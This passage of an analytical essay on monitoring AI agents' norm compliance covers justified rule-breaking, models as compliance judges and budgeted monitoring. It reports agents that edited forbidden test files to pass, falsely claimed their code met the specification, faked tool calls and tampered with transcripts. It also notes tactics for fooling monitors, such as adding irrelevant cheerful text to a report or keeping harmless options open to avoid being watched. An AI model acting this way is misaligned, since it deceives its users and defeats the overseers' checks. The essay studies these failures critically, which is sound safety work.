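An order from a user can also conflict with a norm. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues consider a passenger who tells a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn and points out that the street is empty and has no cameras. They think the taxi should refuse, but that the passenger should be able to override it by acknowledging the violation and accepting liability. A monitor that recorded only the U-turn would then blame the taxi instead of the passenger. The researchers are less consistent about the guide dog. They first say that its user should not be able to override it, because obeying would cause serious harm, but later allow users to override refusals that protect only themselves.

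In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested how language models resolve conflicting instructions. As in Vaid's experiments, agents received programming tasks with a faulty test. They had to follow a written specification, could not edit the tests, and were told that the task would be accepted only if all the tests passed. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 attempts, while five other models cheated in 467 of 600, mostly by changing their code to satisfy the faulty test.

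The researchers then told agents that the specification took priority, and that they should leave the faulty test failing and report the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in 280 further attempts. The new instruction also said that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome, so the ranking may not explain the whole effect. Still, the result suggests that much of the earlier cheating came from how the models resolved an ambiguous conflict. That ambiguity doesn't excuse the 27 attempts in which agents edited the test file, because the instructions forbade editing it regardless of how the agent ranked the specification and the tests.

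### Reasons that nobody can see

A monitor can observe an act but not the reason for it, and actors have an incentive to invent good reasons. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 people about robots that broke one norm to uphold another. Participants disapproved less when the robot named the norms and values it had upheld than when it merely explained its action, even if they disagreed with its choice. A false justification would presumably reduce disapproval just as much among people who couldn't check it.

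Ozer and Nti's agents often gave misleading accounts. In 97% of the cheating attempts, the agent's reasoning showed that it had noticed the conflict, but it clearly explained this to the user in only 30%. In 22%, the agent claimed that its code followed the specification when it did not. Kimi K3, by contrast, cheated 83 times but clearly explained the conflict in 70 of those cases, and it asked the team to correct the test. This looks rather like civil disobedience, though Slavkovik and colleagues would also require the agent to accept a sanction.

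An agent's earlier statements about its principles are not much better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 of Ozer and Nti's hypothetical dilemmas, then cheated in 86% of the programming tasks.

Whether a monitor needs to know the real reason depends on what counts as a justification. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents (2026)* quotes a survey in which a justification shows why a decision was good, whether or not it describes how the agent made it. Slavkovik and colleagues require a justification to reflect the actual decision process. Suppose the guide dog freezes because of a software fault just as a car runs the red light. Staying put was right, and traffic camera footage could prove it, but the car had nothing to do with the dog's decision. The footage might be enough to decide whether to penalise the dog's maker this time, but it wouldn't help the user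 decide whether to trust the dog at the next crossing.

#### Corroboration and the burden of proof

A reason that anyone can give is no evidence by itself. Imagine that a hospital reviews 1,000 cases in which a nurse robot failed to bring water, and that a real emergency was responsible for 100 of them. If all the robots say there was an emergency, each claim still has only a 10% chance of being true. Now suppose that the patients wear heart monitors, which sound an alarm in 95% of emergencies and 2% of other cases. An alarm would support 95 true claims and 18 false ones, so a claim backed by an alarm would have a probability of

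95 / (95 + 18) ≈ 84%

of being true. A claim without an alarm would have a probability of about 0.6%.

If the patients don't wear heart monitors, the hospital has to decide who bears the burden of proof. Slavkovik and colleagues require, at minimum, that an argument be relevant, fit the recorded account and not conflict with reliable evidence. With no evidence either way, all 1,000 claims could meet that standard, including the 900 false ones. If the hospital demanded positive proof instead, it would also reject the 100 true claims. Presuming innocence doesn't settle who bears the burden, because nobody disputes that the robot failed to bring the water.

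One reasonable approach is to place the burden of proof on whoever can most easily produce the evidence. A robot's operator controls its logs and could fairly be expected to provide them, whereas a user can hardly prove that they never saw a rule. The standard of proof should also depend on the stakes, because a robot that expects a penalty whenever its evidence is incomplete may hesitate in a real emergency.

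#### Records made before the act

An actor can make its reason more credible by recording it before acting. If the nurse robot announces which patient it is going to help, staff can check immediately, and the robot can't later adapt its story to the evidence. But an early record proves only that the reason came before the act. When Ozer and Nti told agents that a human auditor would review every change, one Qwen agent edited the forbidden test file after reasoning that an auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary". Qwen was more likely to think about detection when it expected an audit, but it did not cheat less.

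The record also has to be kept where the actor can't tamper with it. Ozer and Nti stored theirs outside the environment where the agents worked. They contrast this with an incident in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, and at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with the transcripts. Even an intact record may be less informative than it used to be. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor (2026)* that AI agents' written reasoning is becoming less dependable as evidence.

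### The case for strict rules

These difficulties are an argument for rules without exceptions. If no reason can justify an exemption, agents gain nothing by inventing reasons, and the monitor only needs to establish what happened. Observers are also more likely to agree, which makes sanctions easier to predict. Exceptions encourage agents to see their own case as special. One of Ozer and Nti's DeepSeek agents edited the test file after deciding that the ban on editing it was meant for "the normal case".

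Strict rules sometimes require the harm they exist to prevent. A guide dog that always obeyed would lead its user in front of a car if told to walk forward. Singh and Singh (2023), in *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, argue that an agent has a duty to break a norm when following it would damage the value the norm serves. Making violations technically impossible can improve safety, but it doesn't avoid this problem. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out that such constraints are not the same as the agent understanding the norm.

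Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *PAVE*, tested a compromise in a simulated town. Before breaking a rule, their agents had to score how legitimate the violation would be, by asking whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation was as small as possible, and whether a lawful alternative would do. If the score fell below a threshold, the agent had to obey the rule. The researchers compared these agents with ordinary agents and with a version without the threshold, all running on GPT-4o.

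| Rate of rule-breaking | Ordinary agents | No threshold | Full design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking traffic rules to escape a fire | 12% | Not reported | 81% |
| Breaking unrelated rules during the fire | 31% | 21% | 2% |
| Copying jaywalkers when late for a meeting | 58% | 39% | 4% |

The ordinary agents were both too strict and too lax. Some waited at a red light while the café burned, yet they often jaywalked just because others did. The full design was much better at separating emergencies from mere convenience. However, a burning building is an easy case, and each agent scored the legitimacy of its own violation, which would be a poor safeguard against an agent biased towards excusing itself. When traffic officers told the agents to hold back during the fire, the agents obeyed 94% of the time, even if their own scores favoured crossing. Yehia and colleagues count this as a success,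 but such obedience would be dangerous if the officer were wrong.

An institution can also keep the rule strict and be flexible only about the sanction, as Slavkovik and colleagues propose. Every breach then stays on record, so an agent that claims an emergency every day will attract attention even if each claim is plausible. Strict sanctions make the most sense where obeying does little harm and false reasons are easy to invent, as with a ban on editing test files. They make the least sense for the guide dog, because obeying could kill its user and others can check the evidence a speeding car leaves.

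## Language and vision models as judges of compliance

Recognising an exception often requires background knowledge that designers of hand-written monitors could not list in full. Language models have learned from large amounts of text how people usually respond to a raised hand, an unattended bag or a medical alarm. Vision-language models, which also take images or video frames as input, can apply that knowledge to what a camera records. Designers can give either kind of model a norm as an ordinary sentence instead of a logical formula.

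Language and vision models are less predictable than Modgil and colleagues' monitor, which always reaches the same verdict from the same reports. A model's verdict can change with the wording of the question.

### What the prompt has to supply

In a typical set-up, a designer gives the model one or more norms, a record of what happened, a question and a list of permitted verdicts. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind. The test used stories set in a household with two parents and two young children. Each story listed 6 to 30 events, such as "Peter entered the study" or "Phone rang". The prompt had five parts, some of which the researchers added only after early versions failed.

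| Part of the prompt | What it contained | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Norms | Ten household rules, such as not entering an occupied bathroom | Telling the model what to check |
| Background | Who the parents and children are, that everyone starts in the living room, that nobody else is in the house | Models confused people's roles and locations, and some assumed extra people |
| Record | The list of events | Evidence of what each person did |
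| Reading rule | An event that the story doesn't mention did not happen | Models invented events |
| Question and verdicts | For each norm, whether someone violated it: yes, no or cannot be determined, with reasons | Keeping answers comparable |

The reading rule stipulates that the record is complete. This is harmless in a made-up story, but when a model sees only part of what happened, the rule would lead it, like Modgil and colleagues' monitor, to accuse people of neglecting duties they had carried out unseen.

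### The household test

He and colleagues gave 80 stories to three models and compared each verdict with the majority view of three human judges. ChatGPT-4 agreed with the majority in 86% of cases, Mixtral in 81% and Llama 2 in 58%.

These figures look less impressive once one knows how rare violations were. ChatGPT-4 missed 51% of the violations that humans found, and reported a violation in 4% of the cases where humans found none. If v is the share of cases with a violation, its overall error rate of about 13.6% must equal

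0.51v + 0.04(1 − v),

which gives v ≈ 0.20. A program that answered "no violation" every time would therefore have scored about 80%, almost as much as Mixtral. Of roughly 164 violations among the 800 cases, ChatGPT-4 caught about 80, and it made about 25 false accusations. One accusation in four was wrong.

Some of the misses may have come from caution. ChatGPT-4 often answered "cannot be determined", and He and colleagues counted that as "no" because the human verdicts were all "yes" or "no". A model therefore got no credit for noticing that a story lacked a fact needed for a verdict.

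ChatGPT-4 did worst, at 62.5% correct, on a rule that fruit and vegetables (except bananas) belong in the refrigerator. This rule may clash with what people ordinarily do, according to He and colleagues. The next-lowest scores were 70% on a rule that whoever is closest to a ringing phone must answer it and 71% on a ban on disturbing the father in his study. The phone rule depends on distances, and the prompt included no floor plan. The word "disturb" needs interpretation, as did the question of whether feedback was proper, which a university's software could not certify.

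He and colleagues conclude that all three models handled prohibitions better than obligations, and norms for particular roles better than general ones. Their averages seem to put some norms in the wrong group. They match the results for individual norms only if the duty to supervise children in the workshop is counted as a prohibition and the ban on entering a couple's bedroom without knocking is counted as an obligation. When the norms are grouped as the paper lists them, ChatGPT-4 still does better on prohibitions (91%, against 82% for obligations), but Llama 2 does worse on them (53% against 63%). A similar swap affects the comparison of roles, and correcting it shrinks ChatGPT-4's advantage on role-specific norms from 13 points to 4. The remaining advantage on prohibitions makes sense, because it is harder to establish that someone failed to do something than that they did it.

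### From text to pictures

Robots and cameras take in their surroundings as images rather than sentences. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models*, Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu (2026) compared how five models reason about norms in text and in images. They took five familiar norms, such as knocking before entering and not littering, and wrote six versions of a story about each. In two versions, the main character complied, with or without praise. In three, the character broke the norm and met silence, gentle advice or a scolding. In the last, a bystander also punished other bystanders for failing to punish the violator, which enforces a metanorm. The researchers turned all 30 stories into four-panel comic strips and asked each model the same eight questions about every story and every strip.

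| | Text | Comic strips |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five models | 95% | 84% |
| Best model, GPT-4o | 99% | 93% |
| Weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 77% |

The complexity of the stories affected accuracy more than the switch from text to pictures. Across text and images, the models' median accuracy was 96% for stories about violations, 91% for compliance and 75% for metanorms. To judge a metanorm story correctly, a model has to work out who broke the norm, who punished the violation and who stood by, and then notice that someone punished the bystanders.

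The drop from text to pictures partly reflects the drawings, not just weaker reasoning about norms. Chowdhury and colleagues note that a few strips supported a different story, in which another norm was at stake, and praise may be hard to draw. GPT-4o had also written the stories and drawn the strips, but it still came first when the researchers had another program redraw the six littering strips. This makes it less likely that its lead came from judging its own work. All five models have since been superseded, so the percentages don't show what the best models can do now.

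### Judging from video

Video adds movement and timing, and it is closer to what a working monitor would receive. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,853 multiple-choice questions based on 1,077 clips filmed by people wearing cameras. In one clip, a hiking partner is stuck in mud, and the wearer could step in to help at once or first move to dry ground. The model has to choose the most appropriate next action and the best reason for it, each from five options. Humans got both right in 92% of cases, while the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did so in 54%.

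Rezaei and colleagues also tested models without the video, giving some only the questions and others the questions with a written description of the scene. The table shows how often two of the models got both the action and the reason right. Always picking the same option would have scored 25%.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Questions alone | 18% | 21% |
| Questions and a written description | 21% | 31% |
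| Questions and video | 40% | 45% |

The scores without any scene are low partly because the researchers had removed questions that a model could answer without it. The weak results with a description are more informative, but Rezaei and colleagues go too far when they conclude that language cannot capture what matters in a scene. Another model wrote the descriptions and may have left out important details. Also, o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, reached 42% from the descriptions alone, slightly more than GPT-4o achieved with the video.

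Rezaei and colleagues read the models' explanations for 100 questions and traced over 70% of errors to faulty reasoning about norms and fewer than 25% to misperceiving the scene. Giving GPT-4o the five solved examples most similar to the question raised its score from 40% to 49%, while random examples raised it to only 41%.

The scores in *EgoNormia* come from models that are now more than a year old. *NoRA* (2026) tested newer models on first-person video and required them to name the visible facts that support an action. GPT-5.2 came first with 0.39 out of 1 for the reasonableness of its answers. It scored 0.44 for finding the relevant facts and 0.38 for connecting them to the right reasons. The two tests use different measures, and stronger models than GPT-5.2 have appeared since, so neither test shows how well the best current models would do.

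*EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a pilot study that took 543 questions from *EgoNormia* and added an answer option describing something visibly happening in the clip. GPT-4o and a Gemini model often chose this option, and their accuracy fell. Adding a random action instead had no such effect. The models seem to have mistaken what somebody was doing for what the person wearing the camera ought to do. A monitor that made this mistake would tend to approve of whatever it saw.

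#### Asking directly about compliance

*VideoNorms* (Varimalla, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests how models judge someone else's actions, which is a different task from choosing their own. Each model received a 15-second clip from one of four American or four Chinese television shows, along with a transcript and a norm, and had to say whether the characters adhered to the norm or violated it.

The scores are macro-F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each verdict and weights the two verdicts equally. Random guessing scores about 50 at best, and always giving the more common verdict scores less. Among seven models with publicly available weights, the best reached 71.5 on the American clips and 64.9 on the Chinese ones. The researchers also removed part of the input for one of the seven, InternVL-3.5.

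| Input | American clips | Chinese clips |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 69.4 | 42.5 |
| Video only | 55.6 | 61.5 |
| Both | 71.5 | 56.4 |

The model did nearly as well on the American clips from the words alone, so a good score on those clips is weak evidence that it can interpret gestures. It needed the picture for the Chinese clips. Varimalla and colleagues speculate that the Chinese transcripts were less accurate, or that people in China convey more through gesture and posture. In either case, the best mix of sensors would depend on where the monitor is used.

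### Keeping the act and changing the context

Tests that score only final verdicts can't show whether a model used the context, because it may have reacted to the act alone. One remedy is to keep the act the same and vary the context. Sauter and Schirmer (2026) did this in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, using 302 dilemmas in which an agent could break a moral rule, for instance by killing a gang leader to save hostages. They wrote up to three variations on each dilemma. One spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another vividly described the victims' suffering, and a third made the victims the agent's own family.

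Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. How strictly a model kept to rules in the original dilemmas did not predict how much the context would shift its judgment. In a survey of 132 people, the shifts were similar in size, but people shifted most when the victims were family (12 points) and least when the benefits were explicit (8 points), the condition that shifted most models the most.

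These dilemmas have no agreed answer, so a shift shows that a model is sensitive to context but not that its judgement improved. The models were also choosing their own actions, not judging another agent's. Sensitivity to context can also be a fault. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added text with no moral bearing to descriptions of everyday situations. Negative text changed the probability that GPT-4.1 would call the behaviour "wrong" by 35% on average, up or down, compared with 23% for neutral text. An agent with something to hide could exploit this by adding cheerful but irrelevant remarks to its report.

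### Online comments with and without the conversation

Content moderation offers a more practical test, because real moderators have already given verdicts and the surrounding conversation is on record. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected 13,371 comments that moderators had cited for violations on Reddit, where each community has its own rules. It paired each one with a comment on the same post that no moderator had responded to. Given the community's rules, a model had to pick the rule that a comment broke or answer that it broke none. Since half of the comments complied, always choosing "No rules broken" would score 50%.

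The researchers then added context one layer at a time. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2 and an openly available model, both of which reasoned before answering.

| What the model saw | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|
| The comment and the rules | 55.0% | 46.1% |
| Also the preceding discussion | 56.2% | 48.2% |
| Also the original post | 57.3% | 49.1% |
| Also labels showing who wrote what | 57.7% | 49.4% |
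| Also any images | 57.6% | 49.5% |

That context changed GPT-5.2's accuracy by less than three percentage points. The model did fairly well on rules similar to those of most communities, such as civility (69%) and self-promotion (63%), but scored below 50% on rules about relevance, evidence and low-effort comments, which depend more on the community's purpose.

The gain may be small because models fail to use the conversation, or because the conversation rarely settles whether a norm was broken. Evidence from people supports the first explanation, at least for abusive language. *Detecting Community Sensitive Norm Violations in Online Conversations* (2021) describes a 2020 study in which human judges changed a significant number of their labels after seeing the context, but the same context did not measurably improve the programs' performance.

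The low overall scores have other causes as well. Kachwala and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it names the exact rule the moderator cited. In one of their examples, a commenter in a forum about Santa Monica tells another "You must work for Dell" and insults a businessman. The moderator cited a rule against calling people paid shills, but GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting others. Its answer counted as wrong even though it had detected a violation and the commenter might well have received the same sanction under either rule. The compliant half of the data is also doubtful, because moderators may have missed violations in comments they left alone. Without a human score on the same questions, it is unclear how close to 100% a careful reader could get.

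The kind of context a model receives seems to matter more than the amount. *VASTU* (2026) tested models on recognising comments that a community values, a task related to judging violations but not the same. Every model improved most when it also saw the comment being replied to. A description of the community by itself had mixed effects and made some models worse.

Models can also use past decisions as context. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) gave models the most similar earlier comments from the same community as precedents. One system, Laya, gained much less from them than others and often detected bad behaviour in general instead of selecting the right rule. Training models on past decisions may work better than showing them a few. In *Asking for It*, Samory, Pamfile and colleagues (2026) trained small models on moderators' decisions from Reddit and the similar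 site Lemmy. These models outperformed earlier systems and also worked on communities and rules absent from their training.

### Asking for missing facts or assuming them

A good judge should notice when the facts don't settle the case. The models in He and colleagues' study tended to invent the missing facts instead. In one example, the rules forbade children to enter crawl spaces, and Llama 2 treated rooms such as the kitchen as having them.

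*RuleSafe-VL* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability separately, using 2,166 image-text pairs and rules drawn from the policies of major platforms. The rules settled some cases, but others depended on who the audience was or why someone had posted the image, as with a breast cancer lesson on a social media platform that bans explicit images. The model first had to judge whether the information was sufficient for a verdict. For the unsettled cases, the researchers then supplied an audience (general or children) and a purpose (none, medical, educational or public safety) without changing the image or text, and asked for a verdict.

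The best of ten models scored 64.5 in macro-F1 at recognising which cases were unsettled, not far above guessing. Spelling out the rules or prompting the models to reason did not reliably help. Lu and colleagues report that models also struggled to use the missing facts when given them. Models were also weak at judging how the parts of a policy fit together, which matters for exceptions, for instance when deciding whether a clause about raising awareness overrides a ban. The best model scored 64.8 on this task, and some models built specially for safety scored below 7.

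Lu and colleagues offered "not enough information" as one of the answers, so their test doesn't show whether a model would point out missing information unprompted. Designers can build systems that do this. For example, ClarifyDelphi, an earlier system that He and colleagues mention, asks questions to bring out the facts a moral judgement depends on. The corresponding step in Slavkovik and colleagues' procedure is when the institution asks the actor for a reason, and a judge that never notices missing information would skip it.

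### Reasoning from the norm or recalling a familiar one

Norms such as knocking on doors and not littering appear countless times in models' training text, so a model could answer most of Chowdhury and colleagues' questions without reasoning from the story's details. Norms that go against common courtesy make a better test. Cheriyan, Savarimuthu and Cranefield (2020), in *Norm violation in online communities*, describe one on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Moderators there usually remove comments such as "Thanks, works perfectly" because they want the site to hold only useful knowledge. A model that judged by general politeness would approve of the comment.

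Models make the opposite error where a community allows rudeness, flagging comments that break no rule. *GMP* (2026) gave models different sets of rules for different settings. With rules for shopping reviews, 72% of the comments that GPT-4.1 flagged were violations. With rules for live chat about video games, which explicitly permitted insults, the figure was 51%. The model apparently kept reacting to offensive words even though the rules allowed them.

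Models can also rely too much on a stated norm. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave them false norms that contradict a country's real customs. When the prompt did not name the country, Llama and Gemma resisted the false norm in only 28% and 26% of their answers. Naming the country should have made the norm easier to recognize as false, but it did not increase resistance in any of the three models tested, and two of them followed the false norm more often. Someone with an interest in the verdict could therefore mislead a monitor that accepts their description of local norms. Together with *GMP*, this suggests that instructions often override a model's factual knowledge of customs but can be overridden by strong feelings in the training data, such as aversion to insults.

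Models cannot rely on recall when the norms are invented. In *NormGym*, human players who had to discover the norm succeeded in 88% of episodes. A model reached that rate only when the researchers told it the norm. This result is encouraging for using models as judges in communities that can state their norms accurately.

### Whose verdict counts as correct

Every score in these tests measures agreement with people, who often disagree with each other. Varimalla and colleagues had three annotators review each judgement that an AI model had drafted about a clip. All three agreed on every main field for 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese ones. They disagreed mostly about which norm was at stake. When they agreed on that, they usually agreed on whether the characters had followed it.

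Test designers tend to discard disputed cases. Varimalla and colleagues scored models on 542 of their 1,011 items, Lu and colleagues removed cases that stayed ambiguous after expert review, and Rezaei and colleagues themselves resolved disagreements between their annotators. This gives a clean answer key but leaves out many of the cases in which reasonable observers would differ over an exception, so a model's score probably overstates how well it would handle those cases.

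Averaging hides disagreement in another way. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) found that models predict the average rating of how appropriate a behaviour is better than individual people do. An individual's answer includes that person's own views, so a system that estimates the average has an advantage in this comparison. It also matters whose ratings are averaged. All of Rezaei and colleagues' annotators were from the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models, including GPT-5, with surveys from 90 societies and found that the models make societies look more alike than they are. A monitor with that bias would be most likely to misjudge people whose norms differ most from the average.

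Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, raise a more basic objection. They name the studies by He and by Chowdhury and their colleagues among those that look for human abilities in language models. Groups of AI agents may form norms by other means, and a search for human-like norm psychology would find only those that happen to overlap with ours. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that make no assumptions about how the agents think:

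1. Do the agents' actions become more alike? If not, there is no pattern to explain.
2. If the agents can no longer reward or punish one another, does the pattern disappear? If it does, the group was maintaining it. If it persists, the cause may lie in the surroundings, as when everyone avoids a road full of potholes, unless the group enforced the pattern earlier.
3. Do similar groups settle on different patterns when the process is run again? If they always end up in the same place, the structure of the situation fixes the outcome, as in a race between trading firms to have the fastest connection.

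In one example, pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level and punished price cuts with temporary price wars. The price level they settled on varied across 1,000 runs. Among these algorithms, a price cut violates the norm, but a language model asked whether the seller had broken a norm would probably classify the cut as ordinary competition.

The objection is weaker against the household test by He and colleagues than Anagnou and Salge suggest. The test gave the models the norms and used human answers only to decide whether events broke them, which is the right standard for rules that people wrote for people. The objection is stronger when a judge has to recognise an unstated norm among AI agents. The correct answers would then have to come from the agents' own sanctions, because human annotators cannot supply them.

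The three tests are also demanding because the second requires someone to stop the agents from sanctioning each other, which an outside monitor usually can't do. Anagnou and Salge suggest replaying the logs of a deployed system and intervening in the replay. They add that language-model agents may respond to a sanction by apologising and then continue the same behaviour. A judge that read only the agents' messages could mistake the apology for compliance.

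## Choosing whom to watch when monitoring is costly

Every observation takes money, time or computation, so even a monitor that judges well usually has to leave some behaviour unwatched. In *Selective Norm Monitoring* (2016), Criado and Such look for the best way to use a limited ability to observe. One of their test cases was medical confidentiality. US states together have more than 2,900 laws restricting how health departments may share information about patients with communicable diseases. Doctors write most records as free text, and nobody could read every record they send out. An institution in this position has to choose which agents to watch, where to put its sensors or which norms to leave unenforced. The right choice depends on whether it wants to detect violations or prevent them, and these aims can conflict.

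### How much watching deters

The detection probability of a norm is the chance that the monitor notices a given violation. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, use the example of an agent that crosses a small grid containing a no-parking cell. Stopping there earns the agent 0.5 if the monitor misses it and costs 1 if the monitor notices. With detection probability D, a stop is worth

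0.5 × (1 − D) − 1 × D = 0.5 − 1.5D

on average. This is positive only if D is below 1/3, so an agent that cares only about its reward will park illegally when it expects the monitor to notice less than a third of the time (ignoring the small cost of moving around the grid). In general, if a violation gains g when undetected and costs s when detected, the threshold is g / (g + s). Raising the sanction from 1 to 4.5 would lower the threshold to 10%.

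A heavy sanction can replace much of the monitoring. But it makes every false positive more harmful, and it may not deter an agent that can leave and come back under another name.

Agents respond to the detection probability they believe in, even if it is wrong. Meneguzzi and colleagues trained 11 agents to expect detection rates from 0% to 100%, then placed them all in a grid where the rate was 50%. Agents that had underestimated the rate were sanctioned more often than they expected, which gave them a reason to reconsider, while those that had overestimated it got no such signal. An institution could use this by watching newcomers closely, then monitoring them less once they had learned to comply.

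Meneguzzi and colleagues add that the agents that overestimated the rate could have earned more by parking. This doesn't fit their numbers, because at a 50% rate an agent loses 0.25 on average each time it parks. It would be true if the real rate were below a third. Even then, overestimating the rate would deter agents only until one tested the rule or heard from another that had got away with breaking it.

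### Watching agents who have the opportunity

Criado and Such's selective monitor can observe only a fixed number of agents at each step. Their method for reconstructing unseen acts works out afterwards what the monitor missed, whereas this one decides beforehand what it should see. The monitor lists the actions each agent could take next and ranks the agents by

rank = (share of those actions that might matter) × (share that certainly would).

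An action matters if it would violate a prohibition or fulfil an obligation. The two shares differ when the monitor is unsure which norms currently apply.

In one example, three people use a file-sharing system that prohibits opening a file somebody else has open. The first hasn't logged in yet and can only log in, so the monitor assumes they will. The second has a file open and can upload, download or close it. None of these actions breaks the norm, so their rank is 0. The third can log out, open a free file or open the second person's file. One of these three actions would certainly be a violation, which gives a rank of 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. A monitor that can watch only one person therefore watches the third.

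Criado and Such compared this ranking with choosing agents at random. One set of simulations used randomly generated agents, actions and norms. The other used the confidentiality laws, with simulated doctors who decided at random whether to check the law before sending a patient's data. The table shows the percentage of violations detected.

| Agents watched | Random norms: random choice | Random norms: ranked choice | Confidentiality laws: random choice | Confidentiality laws: ranked choice |
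|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 26 | 20 | 33 |
| 40% | 26 | 43 | 40 | 57 |
| 60% | 40 | 61 | 60 | 77 |
| 80% | 52 | 76 | 80 | 95 |

The monitor detected 57% more violations on average in the first test, and 32% more in the second, when it ranked agents to decide whom to watch than when it chose them at random. When it chose at random in the first test, it detected a smaller share of violations than the share of agents it watched. This is probably because the monitor accuses an agent only when it is certain that the norm applied, and whether the norm applied often depended on what unwatched agents had done.

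The ranking effectively treats every action open to an agent as equally likely. This suits the simulated agents, which acted at random, but not an agent that intends to break a norm. If such an agent had nine harmless options and one forbidden one, its rank would be only 1/100. An agent that understood the ranking could avoid being watched by keeping many harmless options open.

### Choosing sensors on a budget

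Many institutions can't change what they monitor at every step because they have to buy and install sensors first. Criado takes up this problem in *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems* (2018), using the example of a smart home with three norms. Nobody may turn the thermostat up, nobody may turn it down, and nobody may open the window while the air conditioner is on. A device that tracks the air conditioner and thermostat costs 5, a window sensor costs 1, and the owner has 5 to spend.

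The monitor estimates the value of a set of sensors by its coverage. To calculate this, it takes the share of each norm's parts (the act, and the conditions that bring the norm into force and end it) that the sensors can reveal, and adds these shares together. The air-conditioner device reveals every part of the two thermostat norms and two of the three parts of the window norm, so its coverage is 1 + 1 + 2/3, or about 2.7. The window sensor reveals only the act of opening the window, so its coverage is 1/3, and the owner should buy the air-conditioner device instead. Buying as many sensors as possible, cheapest first, would mean choosing the window sensor and leaving too little money for the air-conditioner device. The monitor would then detect no violations, because it could see someone open the window but not whether the air conditioner was on.

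Finding the best set of sensors is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Criado's monitor instead builds two sets. It builds the first by repeatedly adding the sensor that increases coverage most, and the second by repeatedly adding the one that offers the most coverage for its price. It then keeps the better set, which is guaranteed to achieve at least 32% of the best possible coverage.

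That guarantee depends on diminishing returns, meaning that a sensor adds less the more sensors the monitor already has. Coverage has diminishing returns, but detection may not. For example, the window sensor detects nothing by itself, but adding it to the air-conditioner device makes the third norm enforceable. So the evidence that good coverage leads to good detection must come from the simulations.

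In simulations, Criado's monitor detected 7% to 29% more violations and fulfilments than a rule that picks the cheapest sensors first. In cases small enough to try every combination of sensors, it detected 83% to 89% as many as the best combination did. It can also identify in advance which norms its sensors can check. With a fifth of the money needed for all the sensors, it could fully check 30% of norms in the larger simulations and partly check another 14%. More than half were therefore unenforceable.

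Criado also tested a monitor that predicted the agents' actions and chose its sensors again at every step. It did slightly better than fixed sensors in most of the randomly generated worlds, but took much longer to run. In four standard planning problems, such as logistics and moving blocks, the fixed sensors detected 17% to 114% more than this monitor did. Nearly every action was possible in most of these problems, so predictions were poor. Switching sensors also leaves gaps in the record, so this monitor could not prove that an agent had missed a deadline.

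#### Placing monitors where harm is greatest

An institution that counts every norm equally can catch many trivial violations and miss a serious one. In *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments* (2017), Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi give each norm a number for the harm that breaking it does to society, and each monitor a price. The task is to choose monitors within a budget so that the harm numbers of the norms they can check have the highest total.

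Two shortcuts for choosing monitors have been tested. The first starts with the norm whose violation does the most harm, buys the cheapest monitors that can check it, and moves on to the next most harmful. The second picks the norm whose violation does the most harm per unit of extra monitoring cost, counting monitors already bought as free.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent has a monitoring budget of 10. Breaking norm A causes a harm of 20, and checking it costs 10. Breaking norm B or norm C causes a harm of 15 each. Checking either one requires a camera that costs 4, plus a sensor that costs 1 for B and 2 for C. An agent using the first shortcut spends the whole budget on A and covers a harm of 20. An agent using the second buys the camera and sensor for B, then adds C for only 2 more because both norms use the same camera. It covers a harm of 30 at a total cost of 7.

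Trying every combination became impractical as the number of norms grew, but the second shortcut could handle almost 300 norms in under a second. Both shortcuts did better than simply favouring monitors that reveal something about many norms. The second was usually more accurate, and it found the best solution in three of the eight kinds of problem. The evidence for this last result is limited, because Krzisch and colleagues could compute the best solution for only a few small cases of those three kinds.

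### Why perfect enforcement undermines itself

An institution can also save money by having agents monitor each other, but then it has to give them a reason to do so. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, study a website where agents must not post abusive or copyrighted content. They rule out paying monitors from fines, because an agent could avoid a fine by rejoining under a new identity. Instead, posting costs one token, and an agent that checks a post earns tokens only if it finds a violation.

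This works well if violations are accidental. Suppose one post in five is bad and a monitor earns five tokens for each bad post it finds. The monitor then earns one token per check on average, which pays for one post of its own. Agents volunteer to monitor whenever they run low on tokens, so somebody checks every post and no bad ones get through.

The result changes if agents break the norm on purpose. A good post is now worth 1 to the agent that submits it, and a bad post is worth more than 1 if it appears. If a monitor catches a bad post, the site discards it and the agent gets nothing. Alechina and colleagues prove that perfect enforcement cannot be an equilibrium, meaning a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour:

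1. Suppose that monitors catch every bad post.
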